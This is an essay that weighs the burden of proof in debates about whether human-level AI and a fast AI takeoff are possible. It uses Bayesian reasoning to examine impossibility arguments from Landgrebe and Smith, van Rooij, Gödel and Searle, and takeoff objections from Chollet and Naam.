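The evidential burden has a size, and Bayes' theorem gives it. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose you give a claim a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, and then find evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10 ÷ 109, or about 9%.

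Suppose someone sees the same evidence, agrees that it is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and still gives the claim a 1% chance. Their odds are now 1 to 99, so they must have been 1 to 990 before the evidence (a probability of about 0.1%). That starting point is consistent, but it is much more extreme than 1%, and the person needs to justify it. They can't do so with the evidence, because it supports the claim. They could instead dispute the factor of ten, but then they would need to justify that.

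| Starting probability | After evidence ten times likelier if the claim is true | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 999 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 99 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 9 |
| 20% | 71.4% | 4 |

The last column shows the arithmetic behind the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It also shows why people can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs much stronger evidence to reach even odds than someone who starts at 20%, and arguing about the evidence won't resolve their disagreement about the starting point.

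Doubters also bear an evidential burden. Lowering the probability of a claim from 10% to 1% requires evidence that is eleven times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Aijaz and colleagues argue that when people only want to find out what is true, neither side gets an easier standard, because anything that makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount.

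Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Two independent pieces, each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, have a combined likelihood ratio of 100, which raises the claim's probability from 1% to just over 50%. Two newspaper reports that copied the same press release are not independent, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

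### When finding nothing counts

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is true only when we wouldn't expect to find evidence even if the claim were true. Walton discusses a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy. It would be odd not to count this as evidence that he isn't one.

Finding no evidence tells us more if the investigation was thorough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Bob is a spy, and the FBI never finds evidence against innocent people. If the investigation would catch a real spy 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that Bob is a spy to about 1.1%. If it would catch a spy only 10% of the time, finding nothing barely lowers the chance, to 9.1%.

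Textbooks have treated arguments from ignorance as a fallacy since John Locke. The psychologist Hatice Bayindir and colleagues point out that scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence, and they present experiments that support a Bayesian explanation of when such arguments are good.

A fast takeoff from human-level AI can't start until human-level AI exists, so we would have seen none by now whether fast takeoffs are likely or impossible. People often argue that nobody has ever seen one, which is true but barely changes the odds of a fast takeoff. A long period in which human-level AI existed and improved only slowly would be much better evidence against one.

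People sometimes confuse the question of who bears the burden of proof with the question of how cautious to be. Walton imagines someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as though it is, but his ignorance is no reason to think it more likely to be loaded.

### What happened to past claims of impossibility

Believers in a fast takeoff often point out that experts have wrongly called things impossible. In 1962 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, but very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. This is now called Clarke's first law.

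In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts the most famous example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk in London, and thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons that can split more atoms. By Russell's account, the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours.

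"Essentially solved" overstates Szilard's progress, since he didn't know which element would sustain such a reaction. Chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the walk. Rutherford was right about the experiments he was discussing, which fired charged particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. But he wrongly concluded that all methods would fail because the ones he knew did.

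Other claims of impossibility have held up well. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, or attempts at three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. Mathematicians later proved that all three are impossible with a straightedge and compass, completing the last proof in 1882. Perpetual motion turned out to conflict with the laws of thermodynamics, which physicists worked out in the nineteenth century. Inventors have kept trying to build perpetual motion machines, but none has succeeded.

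It is just as certain that no general test can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. This follows from work that Alan Turing published in 1936. If such a test existed, you could write a program that runs the test on itself, then loops forever if the test predicts that it will stop and stops if the test predicts that it will loop. The test would be wrong about this program, so no such test can exist. Programmers can still often prove that a particular program stops, just as anyone can trisect an angle with a marked ruler.

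We can't learn how often experts are wrong from a list of failures like Rutherford's, because it leaves out the claims that held. If experts had declared 1,000 things impossible and a writer collected the 30 most embarrassing mistakes, the list would look the same whether those were the only mistakes or there were 600 more. Failures are also easier to remember because they happen on a particular day, such as when someone demonstrates a working machine, and correct claims have no such day. There is some bias in the other direction too, since a claim that will fail next year still counts as a success today. Isaac Asimov offered a corollary to Clarke's law: when the public rallies with great enthusiasm around an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

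Citing only perpetual motion and the halting problem would be just as selective. Those impossibility claims have lasted because they rest on laws or proofs that cover every possible design, whereas Rutherford's rested on the shortcomings of the designs available in 1933. The kind of argument behind a claim of impossibility is therefore a more useful guide than how often such claims have failed. Even an argument from physics can go wrong. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was at most about 400 million years old, which ruled out the much longer history that some geologists proposed. The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed that the planet cooled like a solid ball, with no movement of material inside it.

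## Arguments that human-level AI is impossible

Several philosophers and scientists argue that human-level AI is impossible, and some use mathematics to support this. As with Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, the mathematics is mostly sound, and the dispute is about its assumptions.

### The brain as a working example

The simplest reason to think human-level AI is possible is that human brains exist. A brain is made of ordinary atoms, and it evolved without anyone designing it. So the laws of physics allow at least one kind of object to think as well as a person. Anyone who holds that no machine can do this should explain what brains have that a machine would need but could never have.

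The example of the human brain shows that a digital computer could do what a brain does only if computation can reproduce everything in the brain that matters for thinking. It also doesn't show that engineers will find a way to build such a computer. The Sun proves that nuclear fusion can release energy for billions of years, yet engineers have been trying to build fusion power stations since the 1950s. Nor do brains prove that superhuman AI is possible, since no person is far better than the best experts at nearly everything.

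The computer scientist Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical proof could show that thinking isn't computable. Nobody has produced a proof that experts generally accept, and Rapaport concludes that there is currently no reason to believe that AI won't succeed.

That goes too far, because people can have good reasons to believe a mathematical claim that nobody has proved. One example is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives it a 96% chance of being true. Arguments that human-level AI is impossible could likewise be good without being proofs.

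### Complex systems and mathematical models

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have defended the impossibility claim at greatest length. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, started from conversation. They argued that no mathematical model can capture human dialogue, so no program can implement one, and that anything with general intelligence would have to be able to hold a conversation. Their book of 2022, revised in 2025, broadened the argument. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate it and answer critics. It has four premises:

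1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only roughly, in part, and for narrow purposes.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. Reproducing intelligent behaviour takes an adequate model of the whole system that produces it.

One argument holds that no computer can reproduce human intelligence because that intelligence arises from a complex system. In this argument, a complex system is one that never settles into equilibrium and whose parts keep changing how they affect one another.

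They support the second premise with the idea of non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, and what happens to one case can depend on its own past. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a fair coin decides each round whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6:

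average over all players: (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round

one player over many rounds: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5% a round

Suppose everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds. The expected result is about £13,150, but the typical player ends up with 52p, and only about one player in seven makes any money. A few enormous winners pull up the average.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A model learns by reducing its errors on past data, and the usual guarantees that it will also do well on new data assume that the new data come from the same distribution. They argue that human life keeps producing situations from new distributions, so success in training does not guarantee success in those situations.

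The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely, and a program can calculate a winning strategy. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round will typically gain about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their example is simpler than a real complex system, which they think lacks regular patterns. But their argument then depends on that lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity doesn't establish. Ordinary work has many patterns. For example, patients with the same disease tend to have similar symptoms, and most invoices look alike.

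The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove that a system will fail. Doctors learn from past patients and usually cope with new ones, even though nothing guarantees that the new patients will resemble the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people respond well to unfamiliar situations, and they define intelligence as this ability. So at least one kind of physical system can learn from the past and handle a changing world, and Landgrebe and Smith need to show why no computer could.

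### Does intelligence need a model of the whole brain?

The fourth premise is the weakest. Landgrebe and Smith support it by pointing out that partial brain damage or a drug can badly impair a person's thinking. This shows that a brain depends on its parts, but other thinking systems might not need the same parts, just as a tractor can pull a plough without a horse's legs.

Rapaport raised this objection to a draft of their book. He saw no reason why, to think, a machine must model a complex system or survive and reproduce as organisms do. He also noted that a textbook they cite on complex systems, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, describes such systems as algorithmic.

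Landgrebe and Smith describe large language models as partial models of a complex system, and grant that they are very effective at software engineering when people review the output carefully. So a partial model can do some skilled cognitive work, just as skilled people do with a partial understanding of the world. To rule out human-level AI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no partial model, or collection of them, could do nearly all skilled cognitive work.

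In the revised book, Landgrebe and Smith add an argument about practical intelligence, the know-how people use without being conscious of it. They say nobody could ever collect the training data for this. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar objection to early AI, which relied on rules programmers wrote by hand. Rapaport replies that neural networks have since learned a good deal of know-how that nobody can put into words. Their programmers often can't say what patterns the networks use.

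### Two replies from theory

Some critics answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and others proved around 1989. The theorems show that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error, some neural network with a single hidden layer matches the function to within that margin everywhere on the set. These critics argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it.

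Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorems don't show that training would ever find the right network. They add that real environments have no fixed boundary, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. The first point is a sufficient answer, because the theorems show only that neural networks can represent a great many things, not that anyone can build a human-level one.

Other critics appeal to physics. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. For systems governed by quantum mechanics, that computer would itself have to be a quantum one. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists and accept that the brain is physical, make three replies:

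- The principle is a conjecture that nobody has proved.
- Simulating a brain would require the equations and the starting state for about 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody can obtain.
- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment.

The first two replies are fair, but the third misses the point. A perfect simulation of an accountant's brain, given the same invoices, could do the accounts. It wouldn't need to predict its surroundings any better than the accountant does.

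Landgrebe and Smith's reply about particles also weakens their thesis. They say they don't consider a complex system uncomputable once its dynamics are known, and that the problem is obtaining the model. If so, human-level AI is at most impossible in practice, yet they call it "mathematically impossible".

### Benchmarks and new theorems

Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, probably because the models had seen them in training.

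Leaked solutions raise models' scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers them. On SWE-bench Pro, a later set designed to limit leaks, leading models scored about 23% at its release. Landgrebe and Smith concede that some of the drop came from its longer and harder tasks. They also say that flawed benchmarks don't prove their thesis. A bad test of an ability can't show that models lack it, let alone that no machine will ever have it.

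But Landgrebe and Smith do predict that better tests will show that models can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where a token is a word or part of a word. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long paragraph a user types is new, and models answer it. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean that models fail on problems unlike those they have seen. Famous unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of this, since no solution existed for a model to memorise.

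AI solved many such problems in 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the top row of a grid is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a ten-by-ten grid, each formula has over 3.6 million terms. The determinant has a shortcut that needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the grid. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

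According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof shows that for an n-by-n grid the permanent needs at least e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. Any polynomial n^k equals e^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. Both companies' proofs end with diagonalisation, the technique behind Turing's result on the halting problem, but reach it through new and difficult steps. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

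In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a good research paper by itself (quoted in Willison 2025). In November 2026, he described a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that settled a decades-old question about finding the cheapest way to connect the points of a network. The three researchers credited the paper's main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model.

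Some AI results went against what experts expected. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Podcast about the Topic* that in October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. Many computer scientists had built their work on this hypothesis. A model that could only repeat the views in its training data would be unlikely to have refuted it.

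Sceptics can reply that these proofs recombine known ideas. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof about games whose players share entangled quantum particles. The proof starts where Yuen's 2016 work stopped and gets further by using techniques that Yuen thinks specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew collectively. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude for months to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, and reports guiding Claude to the right setting before Claude pulled ahead. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that one number theorist said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

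Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, though, so relying on it doesn't distinguish machines from them. If recombining known ideas is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it may be enough for most skilled work.

A better reply for Landgrebe and Smith is that mathematics has explicit rules and a computer can check every step of a proof, while nobody can check a plan for running a hospital that way. Even Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to carry over only to "anything you can definitely test", which leaves out a lot of work. The theorems refute the general claim that models fail on new problems, but are much weaker evidence about messy work with no clear test of success.

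Landgrebe and Smith take their burden of proof seriously by stating their premises explicitly and answering critics, but they haven't met it. They give no good reason to think that human-level AI needs a model of the whole person, and their second premise is much stronger than non-ergodicity supports.

### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation and that a program for human-like behaviour therefore exists. They then offer a proof that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

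One argument starts with a hypothetical engineer who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The engineer wants a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. The method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

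The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get sample inputs, each labeled yes or no, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge range of problems that most experts believe have none.

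Now suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. You could run it several times on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best program clearly beat chance, you would know that a good short program exists, and if it didn't, you could conclude that none does. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so the engineer can't have a fast learning method.

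Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, however impressive it seems. They call human-level AI possible in principle but infeasible in practice. In the Dutch trade publication Computable, van Rooij calls it simply "impossible".

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) found the gap in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The engineer's method has to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof runs it on data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail on those other patterns, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind, which leaves open whether one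 can learn human behaviour.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out tasks that programs can already learn. If the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, replace human behaviour, the same steps imply that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but programs have done so since 2012. The steps would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

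Human behaviour is highly structured. People mostly speak in grammatical sentences, and chess players mostly make legal moves. A learning method can exploit this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. The same point limits the force of the "no free lunch" theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey. Every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, but some do much better on problems with a particular structure.

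To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough for mathematics and then show that it is hard to learn. They could point to the hardest things people do, such as encrypting a message with a secret random key, but this wouldn't count against human-level AI, because neither a program nor another person could learn to predict the result without the key. An AI can also be as good as a human without being human-like. For example, a program that does accounts perfectly by a method no person would use is at least at human level in accounting.

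Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. But van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove formally that it is infeasible, and a proof with a gap in a necessary step doesn't meet the burden of proof they took on.

### Gödel's theorem

An older argument starts from a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For each such system, Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved it, the statement would be false and the system would be inconsistent. So a consistent system can't prove the statement, and the statement is therefore true.

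The philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are not machines in a 1961 paper, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Lucas argued that any machine that does mathematics corresponds to a formal system, so it can't prove its own Gödel statement, "which we can see to be true". He concluded that a human mind can do something that the machine can't, whichever machine we pick. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books and suggested that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

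The standard reply, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that we can't always see that the Gödel statement is true. We can see that it is true *if* the system is consistent, but the system can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, we would have to know that the system is consistent, and a system able to match a human mathematician might be far too complicated for anyone to know this. Mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few logical axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

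The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that we might be machines without being able to tell which machines we are. We then couldn't identify our own Gödel statement, as the argument requires. People also have limits of the same kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, and this doesn't make him any less intelligent.

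Even if Lucas and Penrose's Gödel argument worked, it would matter little for human-level AI, because hardly any cognitive work involves proving one's own Gödel statement. Machines also don't have to reason like a single consistent formal system. Those that found new theorems in 2026 could guess, make mistakes and try again, as human mathematicians do. Lucas and Penrose stated their premises openly, but they haven't met their burden of proof, because they never showed that people can recognise the consistency of every system that might match human reasoning.

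### Understanding and consciousness

Other critics hold that computers can never really understand anything. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument for this in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. A computer also only manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

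Many philosophers reply that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the person inside doesn't. Searle held that understanding requires the causal powers of a brain, and that a simulated brain built from beer cans wouldn't have them. Rapaport objects that this is circular, because Searle identifies those powers only as the ones that produce understanding and other mental abilities.

Searle's Chinese room argument would not rule out human-level AI even if it were correct. In his example, the room answers as well as a native speaker does. A machine that did as well as people at every kind of cognitive work would be human-level AI, even if it understood nothing.

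Arguments about consciousness are similar, except that the word has two meanings. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to see red or be in pain, from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Most cognitive work needs access consciousness, or something that does the same job, but Rapaport expects computers can have it and notes that computational theories of it exist. Phenomenal consciousness is much harder to explain, and perhaps no computer will ever have it. A critic who uses this to argue against human-level AI would have to name a large part of cognitive work that requires phenomenal consciousness and explain why it does.

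Searle gave serious reasons to think that programs alone don't understand, and philosophers still disagree about whether those reasons succeed. But he didn't try to show that machines can't match what people do. A firm that replaced its accountants with a version of Searle's Chinese room would still get its accounts done, whether or not anything in the room understood them.

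## Arguments that a fast takeoff is impossible even if human-level AI is not

Many sceptics expect AI to reach human level but deny that it could go far beyond that within a year. To show that such a fast jump is impossible, rather than just unlikely, they need to identify an obstacle that no method of building AI could overcome in that time.

### Human level as a ceiling

One possible obstacle is a ceiling on intelligence at or just above human level. That would be an odd coincidence, because the limits on human brains are mostly biological. A brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through a birth canal, and sends signals at no more than about 120 metres a second, over a million times slower than light in an optical fibre. A data centre has none of these limits. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) names only two things he is confident no machine will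 ever do: break the laws of physics, and compute a function that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. People can't do either, and there is no sign that human ability comes close to what physics and computation allow.

A better reason to expect a ceiling is that AI systems learn largely from human writing, so perhaps they can't surpass the people they imitate. If so, programs should stop improving once they match the best people. AI Impacts (2020), a group that researches AI progress, estimated how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player in several games. The last row of this table is a rougher estimate for mathematics.

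| Field | Human beginner | Best person | Time taken | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | About 1994 | About 38 years | Perfect play by 2007 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | Still improving in 2020 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years | Still improving in 2020 |
| Mathematics | About 2021 | 2026, in parts of the subject | About 5 years | Too early to tell |

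Chess has the best data, because the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the top program had a rating of about 800 in 1957, though the source of that figure is unclear. In 2006 a program reached 2902, passing Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest rating any person had then achieved. The average gain over that period was about 43 points a year. By 2020 the top program's rating was 3558, an average gain of about 47 points a year since 2006, so computer chess improved slightly faster after passing the best people than before.

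In draughts, people were close to the limit of possible skill. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before Tinsley withdrew because of cancer. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no intelligence can beat a perfect player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), which warns that some of its data are unreliable, treats that year as the end of progress. Some ordinary work, such as adding up a restaurant bill, also leaves little room to improve on a careful person. But research and engineering have no known limit so close to human ability.

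Go is a good test of whether AI can only match the people it imitates. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017. In May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and in October a new version, AlphaGo Zero, won 89 out of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. AlphaGo Zero was trained without any human games. It started from random moves and was far better than any person after three days of playing against itself.

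Mathematics is the most recent and quickest case. In 2021 the best language models still got many primary-school word problems wrong. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By November 2026, AI had proved VP ≠ VNP, and Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results don't show that AI is better than people at every part of mathematics, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. But if human level were a ceiling, AI could not have solved problems that no mathematician had solved in decades of trying.

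The longer crossing times are some evidence for a slow takeoff. A chess program first earned a US master's title in 1983, and it took another 23 years for a program to be rated higher than any person. AI Impacts also found that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft, though it took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying photographs. But people did nearly all the work of improving these programs. A chess program can't write a better chess program, so the history of chess programs shows how fast AI improves without recursive self-improvement.

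Chollet has recently defended a subtler version of the ceiling. In a post quoted by Towell in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is roughly how much skill a system gets out of a given amount of experience. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where more polishing hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. Such a bound may well exist, but it limits how efficiently a system learns, not how skilled it can become. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, far more than any person could play in a lifetime. It became a much better player than a human professional even though, by Chollet's measure, it was a much worse learner.

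A ceiling on AI capability at human level would rule out any takeoff, even one that lasted a century, but the evidence is strongly against such a ceiling. A ceiling far above human level would limit how far a takeoff could go, but would not necessarily slow it down.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet's 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion doesn't rely on a ceiling. He expects civilisation to build superhuman AI eventually, and denies only that such an AI could then quickly build a better one. He was arguing against a fairly common view. The opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, cites a 2015 survey in which 29% of AI researchers called an intelligence explosion likely or highly likely, and another 21% thought it a serious possibility. His argument runs roughly as follows:

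1. Intelligence works only in a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week, and children who grow up without human company never learn to speak properly.
2. A better brain therefore achieves little by itself. People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, because their circumstances hold them back.
3. The ability to design AI belongs to civilisation as a whole, with its books, computers and millions of specialists. No single person can design a mind better than their own, and no single AI will be able to either.
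4. Civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years, as better tools help people make better tools. Bottlenecks keep its progress roughly linear, and AI won't change that.

Yudkowsky's reply, which MIRI published, goes through the essay almost line by line. Chollet supports the claim that intelligence is always specialised with the "no free lunch" theorem described earlier. Aaronson called the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see it used this way. Yudkowsky explains the trouble with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the next toss from the tosses so far:

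chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (all tosses so far + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a chance of 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 67%. If every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely, no rule would do better than guessing. But if coins have biases, this rule soon learns the bias of any coin. A learner can therefore be general enough for our world without being good in every conceivable world. People evolved on Earth, yet they can work on the Moon, because the same laws of physics hold there.

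The observation about people with high IQs is weak evidence, because human brains differ so little. The mathematician John von Neumann was extraordinarily clever, but his brain wasn't a hundred times larger or a million times faster than usual. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, and Yudkowsky points out that the same reasoning would let us conclude from this that people can't reach the Moon.

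Chollet is right that no single person could build a modern AI system. Yudkowsky replies that large numbers of people often combine their abilities badly. In 1999, Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, with advice from four strong players. A more important reply is that an AI company would run many AIs at once. If it had enough computers for a million copies of a human-level AI, the copies could divide up the work, specialise, and use the same books and software as human researchers. A large population of AI researchers could have most of whatever lets civilisation design better minds. People also regularly build things that are better than they are at particular tasks. For example, the best chess programs would easily have beaten the programmers who wrote them.

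Chollet's claim that progress stays linear is the best part of his argument. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially, even though any of its many inputs could have become a bottleneck. That refutes Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, but it doesn't show that they grow quickly, since growth of 3% a year is also exponential. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, and blames this on human bureaucracies. Chollet's own explanation, that researchers have to train for longer and specialise more narrowly as knowledge grows, seems at least as plausible. If it is right, some of the slowdown would also affect AIs doing research, although they could copy their training from one to another, whereas each human has to learn from scratch.

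The two also disagree about whether human thinking limits AI research at all. Chollet writes that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck". Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but can use only computers, with no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that they might progress only fifty times faster, because they would often have to wait for results, but he offers no measurements. Still, Chollet's argument holds only if the speed-up is close to zero, and it is hard to believe that researchers who could do a year's thinking in nine hours would make no more progress than before.

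Chollet's argument is strongest against a takeoff of hours or days in which one program, cut off from the world, rewrites itself into a superintelligence. Such a program would still have to learn about the world, and some of that learning would take real time. Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience, but that could take three days or thirty years, and Chollet's essay doesn't show that it must take more than a year.

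### Computational complexity

In early 2014 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued mathematically, in two guest posts for the novelist Charles Stross, that AI can't improve itself explosively because the difficulty of designing a mind grows faster than the mind's intelligence. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, called the posts excellent but disagreed with them. Gwern quotes Naam's main example in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Suppose designing intelligence is an N² problem, so that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. Then an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself.

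The 70% probably comes from a square root. If designing a mind of intelligence x is a problem of difficulty x², an AI of intelligence 2 that can solve problems of difficulty 2 can design a mind of intelligence √2 at most. That is about 1.41, or 71% of its own intelligence. But by the same rule, the human team, with an intelligence of 1, could only have designed an AI of intelligence 1. The team must have worked for longer to build one of intelligence 2, and the AI could work for longer too.

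We can repair the example by giving each designer the same amount of time. Suppose the team takes four years to do the four units of work needed to design an AI of intelligence 2. In the next four years, that AI does eight units of work, enough to design a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. That successor designs one of about 3.36, followed by 3.67 and 3.83. Each gain is smaller than the last, and the sequence never gets past 4. This is the pattern Naam had in mind. A reader of his blog plotted several versions and found that the gains shrink toward zero in almost any version where difficulty rises faster than intelligence.

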